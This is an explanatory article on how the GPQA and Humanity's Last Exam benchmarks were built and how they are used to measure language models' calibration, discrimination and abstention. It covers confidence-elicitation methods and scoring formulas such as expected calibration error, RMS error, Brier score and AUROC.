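# GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam as tests of calibration and abstention in language models

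## What are GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and what do calibration and abstention mean?

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are sets of very hard academic questions that researchers use to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in November 2023. HLE came out in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, made it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. HLE's 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from quantum mechanics to classical ballet.

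GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers on which anyone can score a model. Their makers wanted to see how much models could answer, and scores have risen fast. *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper about a later science benchmark, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test was new. The top score on GPQA Diamond, the 198 best-validated questions, is now 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Scores on HLE started much lower and remain lower. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and the top score on the organisers' own leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, is 54.8%.

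Researchers now also use the two exams to test whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong and whether it then declines to answer.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Suppose three models are given an invented question: how many moons of Uranus did astronomers know of in 1900? The answer is four, because astronomers didn't find the fifth, Miranda, until 1948. The first model answers "four" and puts its chance of being right at 95%. The second answers "five", also at 95%. The third replies that it doesn't know.

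The 95% is the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives, in words or by another signal, that its answer is correct. The third model's response is called abstention. The second and third models both score zero on a test that counts only right answers, but the difference between them matters to an editor about to print the number in an encyclopedia. The second model gives the editor a wrong number with high confidence, while the third model's response prompts the editor to look it up.

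Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy across many answers. When a calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy are right. If ninety-five were right, the model would be underconfident. The second model's wrong answer about Uranus doesn't prove it badly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets about one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong. The second model would be overconfident if only forty of every hundred such answers were right.

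*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which HLE's organisers published in *Nature* in January 2026, uses calibration in this sense. If a model claims 50% confidence on a group of questions, it should get half of them right. Scale Labs' leaderboard page describes calibration more loosely, as an average confidence similar to the model's accuracy on the whole test. A model can meet this looser definition even when its confidence is badly wrong. Suppose it states 90% confidence on half the questions and gets a tenth of those right, then states 10% on the other half and gets nine tenths right. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 50%, but its stated confidence is nearly the reverse of its accuracy in each half. The usual calibration scores therefore group answers by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy within each group.

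To be useful, confidence needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right is calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the correct answers.

A model can also have low confidence without abstaining. It may put its chance of being right at 10% and still answer. On HLE in its standard form, it should do this, because the prompt requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, and does not mention declining. The standard form therefore tests calibration. To test abstention, researchers have to change the instructions or the scoring.

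### How Rein and colleagues built GPQA

In a 2026 interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein traced GPQA to a worry about how people can trust a model's work when they lack the expertise to check it. Studying that problem requires questions whose answers specialists can agree on but other intelligent people cannot find on their own. Most of the effort in building GPQA went into checking for those two properties.

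A specialist wrote each GPQA question, which took roughly half an hour. A second specialist in the same field then tried to answer it and commented on it, and the writer had one chance to revise. Another specialist, the second expert validator, tried the revised version. Three non-expert validators, skilled people from other fields with free use of the web, also attempted each question. They are the reason for "Google-proof" in the name. According to *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, in the newsletter From the New World, the phrase means that capable and well-motivated outsiders fail to solve the questions.

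Pay averaged almost $100 an hour. For each question, Rein budgeted roughly 30 minutes for writing, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts, a total of two hours, or about $200. The non-experts actually spent more than 35 minutes on a question on average, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. The whole dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

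Across all the questions submitted, expert validators working in their own field agreed with the official answer 65% of the time. A disagreement could mean that the question was faulty or that the validator made a mistake. The researchers read the validators' responses by hand and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreements adds about nine points, a quarter of the missing 35, and raises the figure to 74%. This adjustment is conservative, as the GPQA paper's abstract (quoted on Belshaw's blog) puts it, since validators can make errors without noticing them. Non-experts scored 34% after half an hour or more with a search engine, about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

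GPQA comes in nested versions. The largest, the extended set, holds every question the writers submitted. The main set has 448 questions. Diamond, with 198, is the version nearly everyone now reports. For a question to be included in Diamond, both expert validators must have answered it correctly, or one must have done so while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

The 65% and 74% figures are for the extended set, not Diamond, but many pages don't clearly separate the two. Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as the 198 most challenging questions, "where PhD experts achieve 65% accuracy". The documentation for Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government suite for testing models, gives the 65% for the 448-question set and then supplies a script that runs Diamond. The benchmark index LabIndex also lists the 65% next to Diamond's 198 questions. Rein and his colleagues measured the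 65% before any questions were selected, so it doesn't apply to Diamond, which includes a question only if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other's wrong answer came from a clear mistake.

The validators' score on Diamond alone would not be a fair human baseline either, because a question was included only if validators had answered it correctly, which inflates their score. A fairer baseline comes from people who first saw the questions after they had been selected. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it had PhD-level scholars take Diamond. They scored just under 70%, against 78% for o1, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress in *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This comparison is the basis for the statement in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 exceeded human PhD-level accuracy on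 GPQA.

| Who answered | Which questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert validators | Whole collected set | 65% |
| Expert validators, admitted slips discounted | Whole collected set | 74% |
| Non-expert validators with web access | Whole collected set | 34% |
| OpenAI's PhD-level scholars | Diamond | Just under 70% |
| Random guessing | Any version | 25% |

The choice of row can change whether a model appears to outperform the experts. A model that scores 67% on Diamond is slightly above the misapplied 65% but slightly below the score of OpenAI's scholars. The strongest current models score above all of these figures, so the choice doesn't change the conclusion for them.

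### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

HLE was a response to saturation, which occurs when the best models all score so near the top of a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. Models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older and broader multiple-choice benchmark. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has said the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing tests were too easy.

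HLE's organisers collected questions through an open contest, whereas GPQA's makers had paid people by the hour. The contest's $500,000 prize pool provided $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries took part, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each had to supply the question, the answer, a detailed solution, and their name and affiliation. Questions had to be original and have a single definite answer that a web search would not find.

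Questions submitted to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) went to human reviewers only after leading language models of the time had failed them. The submission system tested questions with images on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to get a question wrong if it called for a written-out answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices, so that the guess would no longer work.

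The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed those questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with a score from 0 ("discard") to 5 ("top-notch") and advice for the contributor on improving it. About 6,000 questions went on to the second round, where the organisers and the reviewers who had done especially careful work in the first read the questions and earlier comments and picked the final set.

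GPQA's expert validators had to answer the questions themselves and could get them wrong, whereas HLE's reviewers judged whether a question was hard, clear and original. The instructions that Phan and colleagues reprint ask reviewers to check that the answer makes sense, but excuse anyone who lacks the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the problem. A whole review was expected to take three to five minutes. A volunteer-scale project probably couldn't have done much more for research-level questions in a hundred subjects, but the correctness of many answers therefore depended mainly on the people who wrote them. The organisers later tried to fix this by having students from leading American universities solve samples of the questions in full and by running a public bounty programme for errors until March 2025.

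The clean-up explains why sources give different question counts. An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 3,000 questions, while Scale Labs give 2,700 public questions after the review. On 3 April 2025 the organisers fixed the set at 2,500, the version in the *Nature* article. They had removed reported errors and questions that models could answer by searching the web, and had filled some of the gaps from a reserve pool. They also keep private questions to check whether models have merely learned the public ones. Since fixing the set, they have maintained a separate, changing edition called HLE-Rolling. For its September 2026 release, they swapped some easy questions for harder private ones.

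Of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 41% are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, and 10% in computer science. About 14% require the model to read an image as well as text. Only 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options each, and the rest require the model to write a number, a name or a short expression.

That last proportion affects how confident a model should be in a guess. A model guessing at random on GPQA picks one of four options, so its confidence should be 25%. Most HLE questions don't list options, so its confidence in a pure guess should be close to zero. Guessing on only the multiple-choice questions in HLE would earn less than 5% of the total marks.

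### People chose one set, models the other

Rein and his colleagues chose the questions in Diamond based on how people had done on them. Specialists had to be able to reach the official answer, and outsiders' attempts showed whether the questions were as hard to look up as the "Google-proof" in GPQA's name implies. Models' answers played no part in the selection. For HLE, questions were screened against models first, and any question that GPT-4o or o1 could answer was rejected, however good people would have thought it. People then reviewed the remaining questions but did not take them as a test, so Phan and colleagues report no human score on HLE to compare with GPQA's 65%.

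"Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges that filtering out questions models could answer lowers accuracy, and calls the low scores "partially by design". The filter also matters for confidence. When GPT-4o gives an HLE answer with 90% stated confidence, the question is nearly always one that the organisers kept because GPT-4o and other models had already got it wrong.

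## Why are expert-written exams used to study a model's confidence?

To test whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, a researcher needs many answers, each with a stated confidence and marked right or wrong. GPQA and HLE have an official answer to every question, so marking is easy. Researchers also value these exams because strong models still get some questions wrong, non-specialists can't easily tell which ones, and search engines are of little help. All of these reasons have weak points, and strong models now make few errors on GPQA Diamond.

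### A computer can do the marking

GPQA answers are letters. Vals AI, a company that tests models, describes a typical marking procedure on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. The prompt asks the model to give its answer as a letter in a set phrase, and a text-matching rule extracts the letter. HLE is harder to mark because most of its questions have answers that can be written correctly in several ways. According to its *Humanity's Last Exam* page, Scale Labs uses a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to extract the final answer and compare it with the official one.

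A different judging model or prompt can change the mark in borderline cases, such as when an answer is rounded. Judging mistakes matter most when right answers are rare. GPT-4o gave 68 right answers and 2,432 wrong ones on HLE, so if the judge mistakenly accepted 1% of the wrong answers, about 24 false passes would raise its score by about a third. The model that now leads the Scale Labs leaderboard gave about 1,130 wrong answers, and the same error rate would add about 11 false passes to its total of 1,370, an increase of less than 1%.

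Marking by letter can go wrong too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran several models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off responses. It counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers. A researcher can't learn from such a failure whether the model knew it was likely to be wrong.

### The reader can't

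Suppose a museum conservator asks a model whether a solvent will remove an old varnish without softening the paint underneath. Either a yes or a no would be believable, and either could come with a fluent paragraph of chemistry, so she has to rely mostly on the model's stated confidence. She will probably call a chemist if that confidence is 60%, but she may use the solvent if it is 98%.

GPQA Diamond contains questions whose answers most readers can't easily judge. According to Vals AI, a question could enter Diamond only if at most one of its three non-expert validators had answered it correctly. A quiz on capital cities wouldn't serve the same purpose, because most readers would spot a wrong answer or could check it in seconds.

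The validators' low scores show that outsiders rarely find the right answer, but not that they would accept a model's wrong one. Judging an answer may be easier than finding one. A reader who knows no chemistry may still notice that an explanation contradicts itself. She can also ask the model twice, or ask a second model, and treat disagreement as a warning. For HLE, the argument depends on the subject matter alone, because its organisers didn't have outsiders attempt the questions.

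The exam questions are also hard to look up, which serves the same purpose. If a single search could find the answer, the conservator could ignore the model's confidence and check. A model with a search tool could check too, and its confidence would then partly reflect the quality of the page it found.

### How many errors are left?

Leading models give very few wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, which means about seven wrong answers, and even Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scores 95.3% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. In the final table from Vals AI, dated 1 September 2026, 26 of the 138 entries score above 90%, and first and seventeenth place are three percentage points, or six questions, apart.

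Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test as saturated when it revised its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, on 4 September.

Models still get many HLE questions wrong. Without tools, the best models answer a little over half correctly. The top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is 54.8%, and the next is 46.5%. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers only the 2,158 questions without images, Claude Fable 5 scores 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9%.

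The 55.5% score combines answers from two models, because Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and links the refusals to Anthropic's protective policies. A researcher who counted every missing answer as a sign of uncertainty would therefore overstate how often Fable 5 abstains because it is unsure.

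Tools raise scores on Humanity's Last Exam considerably. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that its V4-Pro-0813 model scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published results. That is a gain of about 430 questions on the full exam. DeepSeek doesn't specify the tools, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from looking up answers and how much from running calculations. Calibration figures from runs with and without tools don't measure the same thing.

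Evaluators have also begun to replace the original HLE, mostly with other versions of it. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in the Intelligence Index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from HLE's organisers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on HLE-Diamond with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Artificial Analysis' methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists both GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations. Google DeepMind left both out of the table of 17 benchmarks on its Gemini 4 page, although one of the 17 is the Intelligence Index, which includes HLE-Diamond. Scale Labs still adds new models to its HLE leaderboard. Artificial Analysis now also uses HLE to test abstention. Its index for models that make decisions includes HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions, with an option to decline.

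### Why a confidence test needs both right and wrong answers

An exam is most useful for studying a model's confidence when the model gets a good number of questions right and a good number wrong. A researcher can then check whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. That comparison is impossible if the answers are all right or all wrong. If they were all right, for example, the researcher could learn only whether the model claimed to be certain.

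The size of the effect is easy to work out for discrimination. Take a model's average confidence on its right answers and subtract its average confidence on its wrong ones. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly

1.96 × s × √(1/R + 1/W),

where s is the typical spread of confidence within each group. The smaller of the two counts dominates the result, since its fraction is the larger one. The table assumes a spread of 20 percentage points.

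| Model and exam | Right | Wrong | 95% interval for accuracy | Margin on the confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), GPQA Diamond | 99 | 99 | 43–57% | ±5.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPQA Diamond | 191 | 7 | 93–98% | ±15 points |
| GPT-4o, HLE | 68 | 2,432 | 2.1–3.4% | ±4.8 points |
| Current Scale Labs leader, HLE | 1,370 | 1,130 | 53–57% | ±1.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HLE-Diamond | 680 | 320 | 65–71% | ±2.7 points |

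Suppose a model's confidence really averages ten points higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. GPQA Diamond could detect that gap for GPT-4o, which got about half the questions right, but can't distinguish it from zero for GPT-6 Astra, which got only seven wrong. If even two or three of those seven errors come from faults in the official answers, the estimate is even worse.

Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in any single run, but it doesn't make up for the small number of questions, because every run uses the same 198. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and other settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant.

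GPQA Diamond can still expose gross overconfidence. If a model assigns 99% confidence to every answer and that confidence is accurate, it should make about two errors on the 198 questions. It would make seven or more only about once in 240 attempts at the exam, so seven errors would be good evidence of overconfidence. The exam can no longer show whether a strong model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong, or whether the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time.

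HLE, by contrast, is a better test of confidence now than when it was new, even though models find it less difficult. At its release, models got thousands of answers wrong and hardly any right. A calibrated model with 68 right answers can give 70% confidence to at most 97 answers, because 70% of 97 is about 68. If it did, it would have to give all its other answers a confidence of about zero. The early results therefore showed that models were far too confident, but revealed little about whether answers given with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time. Today the second-place model has about 1,160 right answers and the leader has 1,370. By the same arithmetic, a calibrated leader could give 70% confidence to up to about 1,950 answers.

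### Forgetting a fact and making a slip

Asking for obscure facts is an easier way to collect wrong answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has several thousand short questions that each have one undisputed answer. The question about the moons of Uranus in the previous section is of this kind. HLE's organisers modelled their confidence prompt on the SimpleQA researchers' method. AA-Omniscience is a newer test of the same type, with 3,000 questions that Artificial Analysis keeps private. It scores answers separately for accuracy and for hallucination, the tendency to make up an answer.

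Short-fact questions test recall. A model that gives a wrong date with 95% confidence has failed to distinguish a remembered fact from a plausible invention. It could in principle detect that it lacks the fact before it starts to answer, and the remedy is to look the fact up.

A model can get a multi-step problem wrong even when it can recall every fact involved. In a physics question, for example, it may choose the right equation and then drop a minus sign partway through. If it is still highly confident in the result, it has missed an error in its own working. The model could hardly have predicted that error from the question alone, and a web search won't reveal it. A person or the model itself has to recheck the working.

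Short-fact tests measure recall more cleanly than expert-written exams because they require little else. But anyone with a browser can check most of the answers, so users don't have to depend on the model's stated confidence. Answers to expert-written exams are harder to check, which makes stated confidence more important, but a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed at recall or reasoning. Sources also disagree about what GPQA tests. Vals AI describes its questions as requiring reasoning rather than recall, while the newsletter From the New World denied in an article's title that GPQA is a reasoning benchmark.

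HLE-Diamond makes it easier to study reasoning and knowledge separately, because half its questions test each. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. On this exam, the strongest models now make more errors from missing knowledge than from faulty reasoning.

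### Does confidence on an exam carry over to other work?

The main objection to studying confidence with exams is that few people use AI to take them. Suppose a hospital asks a model to review forty papers on a drug's side effects. The review may make fifty claims, of which forty-eight are right, and leave out the one side effect that matters. It's unclear what "80% confident" would mean for the review as a whole. The hospital could ask for the model's confidence in each claim, but that wouldn't cover the missing side effect.

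One argument for using exams is that long jobs consist of many small questions, and misplaced confidence on each one compounds. In a job of twenty steps, for example, a model might be 95% confident in each step when its true chance of getting it right is 85%. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, the model's confidence implies a 36% chance of finishing without error, but the true chance is about 4%. This is a good reason to care about confidence on single questions. But good calibration on an exam doesn't guarantee good calibration at work, where a model may be able to test its results and correct them along the way.

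If Claude Opus 5.5 stated 68% confidence on every HLE-Diamond question, it would look perfectly calibrated over the whole exam, because it gets 68% right. But it would be underconfident by ten points on the reasoning questions and overconfident by ten on the knowledge questions. An employer who used it only to recall specialist facts would therefore get overconfident answers. If calibration can differ this much between two halves of one exam, a good result on the whole exam is weak evidence about a job with a different mix of questions.

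A direct test would compare a model's calibration on exam questions with its calibration on real work graded by specialists. The nearest evidence concerns reliability rather than calibration. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

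Kelly and colleagues argue that specialised tests measure the upper limit of a model's ability and hide its lapses on simple tasks. The same could be true of confidence. A model might learn to lower its confidence whenever a question looks like postgraduate chemistry, which would improve its calibration on HLE but would not help it flag simple errors, such as miscounting coffee mugs. However, 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception, so the finding is less relevant to text-only work.

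## How is a model's confidence obtained and scored?

A researcher can ask a model for its confidence, read a probability from its calculations, compare its answers across several attempts, or ask it whether a given answer is true. These methods require different amounts of computation and different access to the model, and they can give different confidence values for the same answer. The choice of score also matters, because a model can be perfect on one score and no better than chance on another.

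### Asking for a percentage

HLE uses the simplest method, which is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* reprints the instructions for the judging model, o3-mini. The judge must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer, but it can allow a small margin of error in numerical answers. If a response has no final answer, the judge writes "None". It also copies the stated confidence.

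If a response states no confidence, the judge records 100%. This is a reasonable guess when the model answers without hedging, but it is the worst value to assign when the model declines to answer. The judge marks a response of just "I don't know" wrong because it contains no final answer. Since the response also contains no percentage, it counts in the calibration figure as a wrong answer given with complete certainty.

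Asking for a percentage adds only a few words to each response and requires access only to the model's text. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it is the only method available for many widely used models.

The main weakness of asking a model to state its confidence is that it may use very little of the scale. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for confidence scores from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. More than 98% of the scores were 100, so they were almost useless for finding errors.

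Long reasoning may make a model's stated confidence less reliable, because the model rates its answer after writing out a case for it. The steps that follow an early mistake can still look sound. On four-option questions, confidence in the chosen option should be at least 25%. A rating of 10% is inconsistent with choosing that option, because at least one of the other three must then have a chance of 30% or more.

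### Reading the probability of the answer

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a GPQA question, a researcher can read these probabilities at the point where the model writes its answer letter. Suppose they are 0.56 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.04 for D, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing A's 0.56 by the four letters' total of 0.80 gives a confidence of 70% in A.

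These probabilities are often too extreme, so Kumaran adjusted them by temperature scaling. This divides the model's raw scores for the options by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A number above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Kumaran chose the number using a separate set of questions.

The method takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway. But the developer has to make them available, and many don't. Kumaran tested four reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) on four benchmarks, and had token probabilities for only seven of the sixteen combinations.

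Training can also make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good responses. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it penalises inaccurate probabilities, but later training may optimise for other goals.

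Long reasoning also makes the probability of the answer letter a poor measure of confidence. Once a model has written two thousand words concluding that the answer is C, it gives the letter C a probability close to 1, whether or not the argument is sound. That probability doesn't reflect any doubt that arose earlier, perhaps when the model chose between two equations.

Most HLE questions also aren't multiple choice, so a model may split its probability between equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5". The probability of either answer then understates the model's confidence.

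### Asking more than once

A researcher can also ask the model the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. This needs no special access, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used agreement between just two answers per question to decide when a model should abstain. Four models answered each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent. If they weren't, "I don't know" replaced the answer. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%, removing about four wrong answers for every right one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ratio was about two to one.

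The experiment, including several versions of the instructions, cost $2,778.56. Kalai and colleagues attribute the high cost to the models' reasoning. HLE questions often require much longer reasoning than SimpleQA's short factual ones, so repeated sampling would probably cost more per question on HLE.

Repetition works less well on four-option questions, because guesses often agree by chance. If a model guesses at random ten times, its most common letter will appear about 4.2 times on average, so its apparent confidence is 42% although its chance of being right is 25%. On HLE's written-answer questions, random guesses would rarely match, so agreement is better evidence that the model isn't guessing. But a person or another model has to decide whether differently worded answers are the same.

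Agreement between a model's answers also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it uses the wrong value for a physical constant, ten derivations may all give the same wrong answer.

### Asking whether an answer is true

The fourth method is to show the model the question and its answer, then ask whether the answer is true. The model can reply yes or no, or the researcher can read the probability the model assigns to the word "true". Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and others as evidence that asking a model questions in ordinary language can reveal something about its accuracy.

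Asking the model whether its answer is correct takes one more request per answer. A yes-or-no reply requires only the model's text, while a finer measure requires token probabilities. On long problems, the researcher has to decide whether to show the model its original reasoning. If shown, the model may follow the same faulty argument again. Otherwise, it may have to solve the problem from scratch, which roughly doubles the computation.

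On four-option questions, a model that judges each option separately can also be inconsistent. It may give two options a 60% chance each of being correct, although only one can be. The researcher can rescale the four figures to add up to 100%, but judging the options separately still takes four checks per question instead of one.

Kumaran used a closely related method. After a model answered a question, Kumaran showed it the answer again and had it choose whether to send the answer to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". All eight models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every benchmark they took, though the smallest difference was only about three percentage points.

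### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions with these results:

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 6 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 7 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 8 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 20% | Right | 0.64 |
| 10 | 20% | Wrong | 0.04 |

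The model gets half the questions right, with an average confidence of 64%. At 90% confidence, it is right 75% of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 points. At 60% confidence, it is right 25% of the time, so it is overconfident by 35 points. At 20% confidence, it is right half the time, so it is underconfident by 30 points.

Expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

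Expected calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |c_g − a_g|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_g is the number in group g, c_g is the group's average confidence and a_g is its accuracy. The example gives 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 35 + 0.2 × 30, or 26 points.

RMS calibration error, the figure HLE reports, squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √[ Σ (n_g / N) × (c_g − a_g)² ]

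For the ten answers, the RMS calibration error is √(0.4 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.35² + 0.2 × 0.30²) = √0.076, or about 27.6%. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so it is never lower than the expected calibration error for the same groups.

*Humanity's Last Exam* doesn't print this formula but credits its code to earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. That code sorts the answers by confidence and, by default, splits them into groups of 100. A model's 2,500 answers to HLE therefore make 25 groups.

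The RMS error depends on the size of the groups. If the ten example answers form two groups of five, it falls from 27.6% to 17%. If they form one group, it falls to 14%, because overconfidence on some answers offsets underconfidence on others. But results from very small groups vary a lot by chance. Even in groups of 100, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 50% confidence would typically score about 5% instead of zero. A difference of two or three points between well-calibrated models on HLE therefore means little. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, too few to fill two groups of 100.

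Recording a missing confidence as 100, as the judge does, can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated whenever it answers but declines 9% of the questions without giving a percentage. If those responses are grouped separately from the rest, each of their groups has a gap of 100 points between confidence and accuracy, and the model's RMS error is √0.09, or 30%.

The Brier score, which began as a way to grade weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the average of the squared errors in the table's last column:

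Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is a perfect score. The example scores 0.276. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_g / N) × (c_g − a_g)² − Σ (n_g / N) × (a_g − a)² + a × (1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy. The first term, calibration, is the square of the RMS calibration error and equals 0.076 in the example. The formula subtracts the second term, discrimination, which grows as the groups' accuracies move further apart and is 0.05 here. The last term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.25. The total is 0.076 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.276.

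AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The example has five of each, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in seven. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 16.5 / 25, or 0.66. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

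### Good calibration, no discrimination

Two more hypothetical models answer the same ten questions and also get five right. The flat model always states 50% confidence, which matches its accuracy. The sorting model states 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one.

| Model | Expected calibration error | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 27.6% | 0.276 | 0.66 |
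| Flat model | 0% | 0% | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Sorting model | 45% | 60% | 0.363 | 1.00 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is no better than chance. The sorting model scores very badly on both calibration measures, but anyone who has marked some of its past answers can correct for this by reading 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". This relabelling doesn't change AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order, so Kumaran saw no need to recalibrate the models' stated confidence before measuring discrimination. Relabelling can't separate the flat model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same stated confidence.

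The sorting model is therefore far more useful for choosing which answers to check, provided the user has past results to learn from. A new user without them would probably trust a wrong answer given with 85% confidence. The Brier score ranks the flat model first of the three, so it can't replace separate figures for calibration and discrimination. "Humanity's Last Exam" reports accuracy and calibration error for each model but no measure of discrimination.

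### Does calibration error measure hallucination?

*Humanity's Last Exam* describes the high calibration errors it reports as "indicative of hallucination". Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error only measures how badly a model, after answering, estimates its chance of being right. They give the extreme examples of two models that report 0% confidence in every answer. The one that is always wrong has a calibration error of zero even though it hallucinates every time, while the one that is always right has a calibration error of 100% even though it never hallucinates.

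They also worry that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so in many applications it may be better to withhold the always-wrong model's answers than to show them labeled 0% confident.

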